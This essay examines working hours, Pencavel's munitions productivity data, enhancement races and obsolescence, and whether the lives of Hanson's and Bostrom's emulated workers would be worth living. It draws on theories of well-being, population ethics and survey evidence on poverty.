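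Laws and unions also helped shorten working hours. By the autumn of 1919 most western European countries had passed some kind of eight-hour law, while Britain, Italy and the United States had moved towards a 48-hour week through collective agreements. Employers who could gain from shorter hours didn't always realise it. In 1893 William Mather cut the week at his Salford ironworks from 53 hours to 48 and judged the experiment a success, but most private employers doubted his results. The 48-hour week took another 25 years to become the norm in British industry.

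Economists also disagree about why the decline slowed. *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames the well-off for taking the largest share of productivity gains since the 1980s, which would leave most workers with less extra income to exchange for free time. Employers also pay to recruit, train and supervise each worker, so one person working forty hours may be cheaper than two working twenty. Huberman and Minns suggest that low population density helps explain the longer hours in the New World, because shorter journeys made it cheaper to get to work. Keynes's relative needs are another plausible reason, since a general rise in wages can't satisfy them. But people also worked for things that were good in themselves, such as bathrooms and better medicine, and the figures for hours can't separate these motives.

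Trade expanded greatly between 1870 and 1913, which makes the period a useful test of whether competition between countries must lengthen the working day. A country with long hours might have been able to undersell the others and force them to follow. Huberman found no race to longer hours, and only partial evidence of a race to shorter ones. He thinks each country's laws, unions and politics shaped its response to trade. This counts against the view that rivalry always reduces leisure, though forty-three years may be too short for selection to have had much effect.

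### Output and long hours in munitions factories

Early in the First World War, British munitions workers often worked 70 to 90 hours a week, and some worked more than 100. The government set up a committee to study their health and efficiency, and its investigators collected the data that Pencavel later reanalysed. His main sample has 122 weekly observations of four groups in a large Midlands factory, mostly from 1916. The groups were about 100 women shaping fuse parts, 40 women cutting screw threads, 56 men doing heavy work and 15 teenage boys. Their working weeks ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours. Employers paid most munitions workers by the piece, so they kept good records of how much each group produced.

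Pencavel found that the effect of an extra hour depended on how long the week already was:

- Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours.
- Above 49 hours, each additional hour added less than the one before.
- Output reached its maximum at about 63 hours.
- Workers produced about as much in 56 hours as in 70.

Output also depended on having a day off. For the same weekly hours, it was about 10 per cent lower in weeks when people worked on Sunday. Pencavel estimates that someone working eight hours a day for six days would produce slightly more than someone working ten hours a day for seven. A later paper, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016), examined whether a long week also reduces what people produce the next week, because they have too little time to recover.

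These thresholds are not universal. The sample is small, with few observations above 63 hours, and Pencavel more cautiously concludes that output isn't very sensitive to additional hours above 60. The women who made heavy shells in two other workshops showed no clear falling-off, though most worked 45 hours or less. Wartime patriotism may have helped people work through tiredness. The data also leave out workers who were too ill to come in, so they may understate the harm done by long hours. Office work could be different too. soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* describes a 2017 study of call-centre staff in which 1 per cent more hours in a day went with about 0.9 per cent more calls. That study found no threshold, but it compared working days, so we can't infer from it what would happen in a 70-hour week.

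### What tiredness protects

If Pencavel's estimates are roughly right, even an employer who cared only about output had no reason to demand more than about 63 hours a week, which leaves 105 hours for sleep and everything else. An employer who paid by the hour would normally want fewer, because the last few hours cost as much as the first and produce much less. Pieper would say that rest taken for the sake of output is still part of work, but workers can enjoy a Sunday whatever their employer's reason for giving it to them.

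A technology that removed tiredness would remove this protection. If a drug let people work all 168 hours of the week as productively as they now work the first 49, a worker who never stopped would produce about 3.4 times as much as one who worked 49 hours. Employers who now lose nothing by closing on Sunday would lose a seventh of their output, and a worker who wanted Sunday off would have to compete with people who didn't.

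But tiredness can't be the only thing that protects leisure. People in wealthy countries work around half of the 63 hours a week at which the munitions workers' output peaked. Most of the difference must come from other things, such as laws, unions, part-time work and the wish for free time. These could survive the invention of the drug. Some people who never felt tired might want to work more, which would be fine if they could still stop.

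Tiredness did not protect the munitions workers very well either. In the first half of 1916, a survey of more than 3,000 men at eight armaments factories found that over a third of those aged 41 or older were working 70 to 100 hours a week. Pencavel estimates that the extra hours in the longest of these weeks added nothing to output. Employers can take away people's rest by mistake, and a protection that depends on productivity works only if employers notice how productivity changes.

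### A race for the same prize

People may work harder to stay ahead of one another even when nobody orders them to. Suppose two equally good architects, Anna and Ben, are competing for a contract worth 10 to the winner. Each has an even chance of winning, so the contest is worth 5 to each on average. Either can buy a memory upgrade for 3. If only one buys it, that person is certain to win. If both do, their chances are even again.

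| | Ben doesn't upgrade | Ben upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna doesn't upgrade** | Anna 5, Ben 5 | Anna 0, Ben 7 |
| **Anna upgrades** | Anna 7, Ben 0 | Anna 2, Ben 2 |

The upgrade in this example is a purely positional good. If Ben doesn't upgrade, Anna gets 7 by upgrading instead of 5, and if he does, she gets 2 instead of 0. She does better by upgrading in both cases, and the same is true for Ben. They both upgrade and end up with 2 each, although they would have had 5 each if neither had upgraded.

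The race gets worse if a new upgrade appears before the client decides. Anna and Ben can't recover the first 3 they spent, so they face the same choice again and both spend another 3. Each has now paid 6 for an even chance of winning 10, an average loss of 1. Both would have done better not to compete, even though each purchase made sense at the time.

Suppose a better memory is also worth 4 to its owner because she likes remembering poems and her children's early years. If both architects buy one, each ends up with 6 and is better off than before the race. If the benefit is worth only 1, each ends up with 3 and is worse off than before, even though the upgrade has some value apart from rank. The race leaves them both better off only if that value exceeds the upgrade's cost.

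An upgrade can also benefit people outside the contest. If it helped Anna and Ben design safer buildings, the future occupants might gain far more than the 6 that the two architects spent between them. An agreement not to upgrade would then leave the architects better off and the occupants worse off. So an upgrade is not necessarily wasteful just because nobody gains in rank, and a society that wanted to stop such races would have to look at who else benefits.

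### Sparrow on obsolete enhancements

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that rapid enhancement could make people worse off even if it gave them abilities worth having for their own sake. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015), he asks what would happen if human enhancements improved as quickly as consumer electronics. An enhancement would look clumsy after five years and embarrassingly out of date after ten. People may not be able to replace changes made to their genes before birth the way they replace an old phone.

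Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's Child*, applies the argument to gene editing:

1. Meaningful genetic enhancement will probably require editing embryos, which parents can do only once for each child.
2. People have reason to discuss such enhancement now only if the technology is likely to improve rapidly.
3. If it does, a child conceived in 2035 will have better enhancements than one conceived in 2030, and a child conceived in 2040 will have better ones still.
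4. Every enhanced person will therefore become obsolete, perhaps while still young.

Sparrow suggests that people are now at the peak of their powers relative to others for perhaps twenty or thirty years. In an "enhanced rat race", that period might shrink to two or three years in their early twenties. They would be wise to work furiously before employers came to prefer younger people. They might also regret having been born too early. Sparrow cites some evidence that people mind being socially inferior more than they enjoy being superior, so the pleasure of outranking their elders might not make up for being outranked by younger people.

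His point about employment extends the architects' case. Even if Anna's memory is worth far more to her than it cost, she can still lose every contract to people born ten years later, whether or not she ever cared about beating anyone. Sparrow concludes in the 2015 paper that people might reasonably prefer to ban some enhancements that they can't update, even though each person would have reason to choose them if they were allowed.

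In the 2019 paper, Sparrow adds that obsolescence would change how people understand themselves. We usually call things obsolete when someone has made a better version. He fears that if people ranked generations this way, they would see human beings as products to be improved. He doesn't offer a final verdict on genetic enhancement, and admits that it is somewhat quixotic to oppose a technology because it might get better.

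### Replies to Sparrow

Sparrow assumes rapid progress for the sake of argument but doubts it will happen. *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* (Schaefer 2019) explains why it is unlikely. Thousands of genetic interactions influence traits such as intelligence, and researchers might have to wait until an edited child grew up to learn whether a change had worked, so they couldn't know within five or ten years that one set of edits was better than another. Many changes would also involve trade-offs. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited twin girls in 2018 to resist HIV, but the gene he targeted may also affect susceptibility to West Nile virus. These problems are a strong objection to the forecast of rapid progress for embryos, but a weaker one for enhancements that people could test quickly, such as implants or software.

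In *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, Savulescu objects that Sparrow would deny people large benefits because others might later receive larger ones. He imagines one generation living to 160 and the next to 320. Someone would have good reason to be angry if a law had stopped his parents from giving him eighty more healthy years, even if people born later would have lived far longer. Savulescu also thinks people can learn to be less envious and governments can distribute enhancements fairly.

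He is right that a long life is worth having however long one's neighbours live. But getting rid of envy would solve only part of the problem. An employer can prefer a more capable applicant without envying or despising the one he turns away, and she still has to pay her rent. Savulescu's appeal to fair policy is a better answer, provided that governments adopt such policies.

Klincewicz and Frank (2019), in *Genomic Obsolescence*, answer the claim about products by arguing that people wouldn't lose their moral status because others had better genes, just as a car with an old engine is still subject to the speed limit. They also point out that widespread assisted reproduction hasn't led people to treat the children born from it as products. This is reassuring about how parents would see their children, but it is weaker evidence about employers, who already compare applicants by what they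 can produce.

Danaher, who elsewhere defends a life of games, suggests a more radical response in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*. He argues that obsolescence is a disaster only if people value a life mainly for what it produces. He thinks robots and AI threaten to make people obsolete much sooner than gene editing does, and that the threat could encourage people to value play, relationships and personal fulfilment instead. Some enhancements might make people more playful. His proposal would suit people with a secure income, but if people still had to earn a living, a worker who became more playful and less productive would be the first to lose her job.

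### Emulations and posthumans

The record of the past 150 years comes from humans whose wages were mostly rising. If Bostrom is right that emulations could multiply until they earned little more than the cost of running them, their wages might fall a long way. Lewis's explanation implies that they would then work longer hours. Using the American figure of 0.27, someone who worked 48 hours a week would work about 58 if her wage halved, and about 89 if it fell to a tenth. This calculation extends a relationship from 1890 to 1930 far beyond the conditions that produced it, so it isn't a forecast. It does illustrate why the fall in hours as wages rose is poor evidence about how long people would work if wages fell.

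Pencavel's thresholds may not apply to emulations or posthumans either. A faithful emulation would presumably get tired, because the person it copied did. But its owner could save a copy when it was well rested, run it until it began to make mistakes, and then restart from the saved copy instead of giving it a day off. A posthuman might not need sleep at all.

Emulations and posthumans might also avoid the trap that Sparrow describes, since his argument depends on enhancements that people can't update. A woman who could install each new ability as it appeared wouldn't become obsolete. But like the architects when the second upgrade went on sale, she would have to keep buying for as long as her rivals did.

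## When is a life of constant work worth living?

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which nearly all workers are brain emulations, or ems. Most ems spend most of their time working and earn little more than it costs to run them. Hanson thinks their lives could be worth living. Some readers accept his economics but find the result horrifying, so they disagree with him mainly about what makes a life worth living.

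### The economy of *The Age of Em*

On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson said he expects that once emulations are cheap, people will lose their jobs to them, because emulations could do almost any work that people do. Like Bostrom, he expects emulations to multiply until wages fall to near subsistence, where he says wages have been for most of human history. Employers could copy whoever they liked, so most emulations would be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people.

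He estimates that this economy would double in size about once a month, compared with about once every fifteen years today. A typical emulation would run around a thousand times faster than a human brain, so she would live through roughly a century in that month. By then her mind would be too fragile to compete with younger workers, and she would retire.

Biological humans might do well out of this. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2011) that he and Hanson had almost come to agree about it. Humans could stay rich because they would own land, capital and robots, while the machine minds would have only their wages. One of his readers pointed out that many people own none of these things, and that a wage as low as a machine's running costs probably wouldn't be enough to feed a human.

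Caplan also warns against reading too much into the word "subsistence". In *Good News About Subsistence* (Bet On It), he argues that people who could afford only enough children to replace themselves might still have superb art, science and virtual reality, and that anyone who gave up having a child could buy a lot of fun. A reader at Econlib suggested that machine minds could work half the day and spend the other half as Emperor of the Galaxy.

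Even if entertainment is cheap, free time is expensive, because an emulation has to pay for her computer even when she isn't working. If an hour of work pays for 1.2 hours of running time, she must work 20 hours to pay for a 24-hour day. If competition cuts that to 1.05 hours, she must work nearly 23. She could work in a virtual palace, because scenery costs almost nothing, but she would have only about an hour a day for anything else.

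### From one sushi chef to trillions of workers

Hanson gives his case in Overcoming Bias' *Jiro Lives Worth Living*, a post on his blog about a documentary film. Its subject, Jiro Ono, is an 85-year-old chef who has made sushi for more than seventy years and would rather work all day, every day, than do anything else. The film critic Roger Ebert wondered whether Jiro had regrets or unfulfilled wishes. But Hanson hadn't seen anyone describe the film as the tragedy of a wasted life, and many people think Jiro's life exemplary. He then changes the case step by step:

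1. Jiro isn't rich. He gives his sushi away and has enough food, warmth and health, but few luxuries. Since he is nearly always at work, he may hardly notice.
2. He makes plywood instead of sushi, with the same skill and fascination.
3. Other workers improve until he is only average. The work absorbs him as much as before, except when he thinks about his rank.
4. Trillions of copies of the few hundred most dedicated workaholics fill a world, mostly working for near-subsistence wages but with enough food, warmth and health.

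If Jiro's life is worth living, and no step from his life to the copies' lives takes away what makes it so, then the copies' lives are worth living too. The first step is persuasive. Jiro's work also suits the argument because he never finishes making sushi, so he avoids the trouble Setiya's scientist had with projects that end.

The step about rank is less secure. A commenter at Overcoming Bias thought people do need to feel superior to others, but only at something they consider important. A tough man and a devout man can both be satisfied, each looking down on the other. This works well in a varied population, but a million copies of Jiro would all want to be the best at the same thing.

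Jiro could have gone home at any time in seventy years, so his staying is good evidence that he loved the work. We can't infer the same about a copy who must keep working to pay for her next hour. Employers would also choose whom to copy by what they produced, and the most productive person in a dull trade may not find it fascinating. So Hanson shows that constant work for low pay can be part of a life worth living, but he doesn't show how many of the trillions of copies would be like Jiro.

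Hanson titled another of his essays "Poor Folks Do Smile", and there is some evidence that they do. An essay from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, reports that Afghans are as happy as Latin Americans and 20 per cent more likely than Cubans to smile on a given day. The essay takes this as a sign of how well people adapt to hardship. But Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) cites survey data in which people living in poverty don't share the romantic view that some others have of it. Both findings can be true, since someone can smile every day and still think her life is going badly. Hanson only needs to claim that poor people's lives contain more good than bad, and people who badly want to escape poverty might well agree that theirs do.

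### Whether the most productive worker would be happy

Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, warns readers not to judge a life of constant work by how they would feel in the worker's place. Engineers could adjust an emulated worker's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery, so she might not hate working constantly and never seeing her family again, as most people would. In an unregulated economy, the owners who had invested in her would choose the mood that earned them the most, so how she felt would depend on which mood makes people work best.

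Human happiness gives some grounds for optimism. Bostrom cites worldwide surveys in which people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Surveys of how often people have recently had good and bad feelings put the balance at about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. If moderate happiness has helped people succeed in most times, places and occupations, it might help emulations too. Bostrom finds this inference weak, because a temperament that suited hunters on the African savannah needn't suit a modified mind in a virtual office. Cheerfulness may also have spread because it signaled to others that a person was healthy and well liked, and an employer might have no use for such a signal.

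Gloomy workers might be better at most jobs. Happy people may be more prone to fanciful ideas, while sullen or anxious people may keep to the task and worry about mistakes. Bostrom imagines someone running on a steep treadmill, heart pounding, who won't get a break until she dies in a little over 49 years. He doesn't predict this, but says we can't rule it out. He takes the hopeful case just as seriously. Emulations needn't suffer hunger, illness or injury, and if "joyful eagerness" turned out to be the most productive state, their world could be close to paradise.

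A commenter at Overcoming Bias argued that a ruthless firm would hire emulations who thought deletion was a horrible death, because they would work as hard as they could to avoid it. Hanson, whom the commenter quotes, instead expects this world to fill with people who do not much mind the end of a temporary copy, presumably because they are readier to make such copies. Fear makes people work hard, but it also makes them hide their mistakes, so whether fearful workers are better may depend on the job. Owners may also misjudge which mood works best, just as the employers in Pencavel's study misjudged the best length for a working week.

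Given this uncertainty, Bostrom thinks it would be valuable to have someone who could step in if things went badly, and perhaps to give workers a way to end their lives if these became worse than nothing. The second safeguard is weaker than it seems, because if an owner kept copying the workers who never used it, soon none of the staff would, whether because they were happy or because they couldn't bring themselves to die.

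### What theories of well-being say about a contented worker

Suppose engineers design a clerk who checks insurance claims for 23 hours a day, loves the work and wants nothing else. Parfit's three kinds of theory give different accounts of how well her life goes.

On a pleasure theory, her life is excellent as long as the enjoyment lasts, even though that enjoyment comes from insurance claims and she has no friends she could miss.

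A simple desire theory gives the same answer, since she wants one thing and gets it all day. Parfit uses an example to show why this theory may be too simple. He imagines giving someone an addictive drug, with ample supplies for life, that makes him wake each morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The man will have thousands more fulfilled desires, but hardly anyone would think his life had improved. Parfit suggests that a desire theory could count only global desires, which are about how one's life should go as a whole. The addict's global desire is for the life he had before. Counting only global desires explains what would be wrong with turning a contented violinist into the clerk, but it doesn't change the answer for a clerk who has never wanted any other life, because her global desire is also to go on checking claims.

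Some desire theories count only what a person would want if she were fully informed. The clerk could learn all about friendship and still prefer the claims, if the engineers made her that way. One could ask what she would want if her mind were less restricted, but she might then be a different person.

An objective list theory can count love, friendship, play and most of what there is to understand among the goods she lacks. She does have pleasure, and some achievement if the claims matter to anyone. But missing a good thing isn't the same as suffering a bad one, so her life may still contain more good than bad.

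The theories disagree more sharply about other kinds of worker:

| Worker | Pleasure theory | Desire theory | Objective list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves the work and wants nothing else | Excellent | Excellent | Good, but with a great deal missing |
| Feels almost nothing and wants nothing else | Close to neutral | Excellent | Slightly good, if the work achieves something |
| Works because she is terrified of deletion | Bad | Mixed, since she stays alive but wants to be free of the fear | Bad, apart from any achievement |

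A contented worker's life is therefore probably worth living on all of these theories, though they disagree about how far it falls short of other lives. Whether she is in fact content matters much more than which theory is right. If her selected or modified mind turned out not to be conscious, a possibility that worried Bostrom, a pleasure theorist would say that her life contained nothing good or bad.

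### Contentment that somebody designed

Many people will feel that the clerk's happiness doesn't count, because someone manufactured it to make money. The usual reply is that human contentment also has causes people didn't choose. Some people are cheerful because of their genes, and others because they had kind parents. Parents evolved to delight in their babies because those who did left more descendants, and few people think this makes their delight fake.

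Happiness can be real even if its origins are ill-fitting, so the reply succeeds against anyone who says that the clerk only seems happy. It is less successful against the complaint that we can learn so little from her happiness. Jiro's contentment is some evidence that his life suits him, because he might have become bored or lonely and he didn't. The clerk would be equally content if her employer gave her meaningless forms or switched off the last hour of her day. On an objective list theory, she could lose the little achievement she had without noticing.

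Human contentment has a milder form of this problem. According to Brookings, people can adapt to poverty, illness, crime and corruption, which makes them easier to satisfy than perhaps they should be. The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that people in lasting hardship may shrink their desires to fit what they can get. But such people usually keep some ability to want more, which the clerk's designers deliberately removed, and they seldom ask to go back when their circumstances improve.

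One can also object to what the designers did without denying that her life is good. Bostrom notes that even if every worker were always pleased, the outcome might be deeply wrong on other moral grounds. A man who had children to staff his factory would have treated them badly even if they all loved factory work, but that gives the children no reason to regret being alive.

The objection about design applies only partly to Hanson's world. Copies of Jiro would love making sushi because Jiro does, so nobody would have to design them to be content. Employers would only choose which contented people to copy. Over time they might also edit the copies to be slightly more diligent, and it would be hard to say at what point Jiro had become the clerk.

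### Lives worth starting and lives worth continuing

Whether a life is worth living can depend on whether it has already begun. Suppose an emulation goes through 30 dreary years of training, each worth −1 to her, and then has 20 years of work she enjoys, each worth 1. Her life totals −10, so it wasn't worth starting. But on the day she finishes training, she has 20 good years ahead, so her life is worth continuing. Conversely, a happy life that is about to end in years of pain can have been worth starting but not be worth continuing.

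The two questions can also differ because a living person has more at stake. In Williams's terms, she has categorical desires that death would frustrate, while someone who never exists has none. The philosopher David Benatar argues that we need a much stronger reason to end a life than to refrain from starting one. He also thinks no life is worth starting. Few people accept that, but they can still use his distinction.

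Copying blurs the distinction because a new copy of an adult wakes up with the original's plans and attachments. She has reason to go on from her first minute, even if her employer made her for a single week's work. If he asks whether she wants to continue, she will very likely say yes. One reader of Overcoming Bias objected to this kind of reasoning, saying that even overworked slaves want to stay alive and that this doesn't justify how hard their owners work them. Wanting to go on living shows at most that a life is worth continuing, and sometimes only that the person is afraid of dying.

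People also disagree about whether it is good to start a life that will be poor but worth living. In *Identity and Misanthropy*, Caplan says it is misanthropic to prefer no one to someone if nobody else is affected. His critic objected that this would make it bad for Caplan to type a blog post when he could have been having a child. Caplan answered that he had only been attacking the view that an additional poor person makes things worse. One can believe that a new life improves the world without believing that everybody has a duty to create as many as possible. An employer who could copy a worker a million times would still want to know whether the millionth copy made things better.

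### Many small lives or a few large ones

The computers that run an emulation economy could support a huge number of workers or far fewer people with time and money to spare. Suppose that the choice is between 1,000 lives at welfare 1, where 0 is the line for a life worth living, and 10 lives at welfare 80. Three ways of comparing populations give these results:

| View | 1,000 lives at welfare 1 | 10 lives at welfare 80 |
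|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 1,000 | 800 |
| Average welfare | 1 | 80 |
| Total above a critical level of 0.5 | 500 | 795 |

The total view favours the larger population. Caplan says in Bet On It that, as far as he understands, Hanson cares about aggregate welfare and so would deny that he was forecasting doom. The total view also leads to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of people with wonderful lives, one can imagine a much larger population that would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living, because their tiny amounts of welfare add up to more.

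Parfit found a route to similar conclusions that doesn't start from the total view, so rejecting that view may not be enough to avoid them. Suppose we add 990 people at 0.1, whose existence harms nobody, to the 10 people at 80. It is hard to see how this makes things worse. Compared with this mixed population, 1,000 people at welfare 1 have a higher total (1,000 against 899), a higher average (1 against about 0.9) and perfect equality, so that outcome seems better. If adding the 990 people didn't make things worse, then 1,000 lives at welfare 1 are no worse than 10 lives at 80.

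A commenter at Overcoming Bias rejected the first move because adding the 990 people lowers the average and makes the population less equal. He would stop population growth at the point where each new person takes more from society than she adds, and as a rough guess would never use more than half of any new resources to create people. The average view also rejects the first move, but it implies that adding an eleventh person at welfare 79 would make the world worse, even though she would have a marvellous life.

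On a critical-level view, a new life adds value equal to its welfare minus some fixed level above zero. In this example, any level higher than about 0.2 is enough to favour the 10 people. But with a level of 0.5, a larger number of small lives would still come out ahead, since 1,591 lives at welfare 1 would score 795.5. Only a level of 1 or higher would prevent this however many such lives were added. Lives below the critical level also count as a loss, even though they are worth living. With a level of 0.5, adding 200 people at welfare 0.4 scores −20, while adding one person in misery at −10 scores −10.5. On this view, then, adding the miserable person is better, which seems at least as repugnant as the conclusion the view was meant to avoid.

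Every theory of population has problems, but Hanson's future needn't be an example of the Repugnant Conclusion. The workers would earn wages near subsistence, but Jiro's story suggests that a person with very little money could have a life nearer 60 than 1. A thousand lives at 60 would total 60,000, compared with 800 for 10 lives at 80, and the average would be only a quarter lower. If the workers are more like the runner on Bostrom's treadmill, their lives fall below zero, and on the total view every copy makes things worse. The choice between theories of population matters most if the workers' lives are only just worth living, and nobody has reliable evidence that they would be.

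### What people say they would give up to avoid poverty

Surveys can at least show how people value a poor life against a shorter one. The most direct recent attempt is *For Shorter or Poorer* (Decerf, Sterck and Hoy, 2025), a Melbourne Institute working paper last revised in March 2026. For the paper, YouGov surveyed nearly 20,000 internet users in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents imagined having a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. A drug could give them 1 to 40 extra years, but they would live below their country's poverty line for the rest of their lives. In another version, the drug would halve their household income.

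The researchers used these choices to estimate θ, the share of a year's well-being that someone loses by being poor. If θ is 0, poverty doesn't reduce well-being, and if it is 1, a poor year is worth no more than being dead. Suppose a woman has 10 years left and the drug would give her 5 more. If she values later years as much as sooner ones, she should take it if 15 poor years are worth more than 10 ordinary ones, which is true when θ is below one third. The researchers varied the numbers to see how many people's θ lay below each threshold.

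Only 8 per cent of respondents had no interest in the drug when it was free, but the figure rose to 27 per cent when it cost half their income and 53 per cent when it meant poverty. The average θ was 0.71 and the median 0.95. The median in the second wave of the survey was also 0.95, which implies that fewer than half of those respondents would have taken the drug even if it turned 4 years of life into 44 years of poverty. Questions about halving income gave lower bounds for θ of a little over 0.5. Decerf and colleagues conclude that losing a year of life is about as bad as spending one to two years in poverty. They suggest 0.75 as a working value for θ, which would make a poor year worth a quarter of an ordinary one.

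The pattern was similar across age groups, incomes and levels of education. Showing people photographs of a poor household in their own country made little difference. Nigeria had the lowest average, at 0.56, and Colombia the highest, at 0.80. Sixty-seven per cent of respondents thought that most people in their country would rather live to 50 free of poverty than to 75 in poverty.

These answers would count against Hanson's view if taken at face value, since they put life in poverty not far above the point where life is worth living, but there are good reasons to doubt them. The American poverty line in the study was 16,800 dollars per person a year, far more than most of the world's people live on. If an American's life at that level were worth only a twentieth of an ordinary one, billions of lives would be hardly worth living, and the people living them don't seem to think so. The respondents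 were also mostly people who weren't poor, imagining that they and their families had fallen into poverty. They may have been frightened more by the fall than by poverty itself, and someone who had always lived on that income wouldn't have experienced such a fall.

The study also can't show how many people think poverty is worse than death, because Decerf and colleagues assume it never is. They assume this for policy reasons, since policymakers can hardly treat a poor person's death as an improvement, but they acknowledge that some destitute people might be exceptions. Since every respondent was already alive, the answers are about whether a life is worth continuing on worse terms, and are little evidence about whether one is worth starting.

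Happiness surveys don't identify the point at which life stops being worth living. They can show that Afghans smile more often than Cubans, or that the average person scores 3.1 out of 4, but researchers have to assume where that point falls on the scale or ask people where they would put it.

None of these surveys asked about constant work. Poor respondents still have evenings, festivals and families, but an emulation who worked 23 hours a day might have none of these, though she would never be cold or ill. Researchers could ask her the drug question directly, by asking how many years of such work she would accept in exchange for one year of leisure. Her answer would be better evidence than ours, unless her employer had already asked workers the same question and copied only those who gave the answer he wanted.
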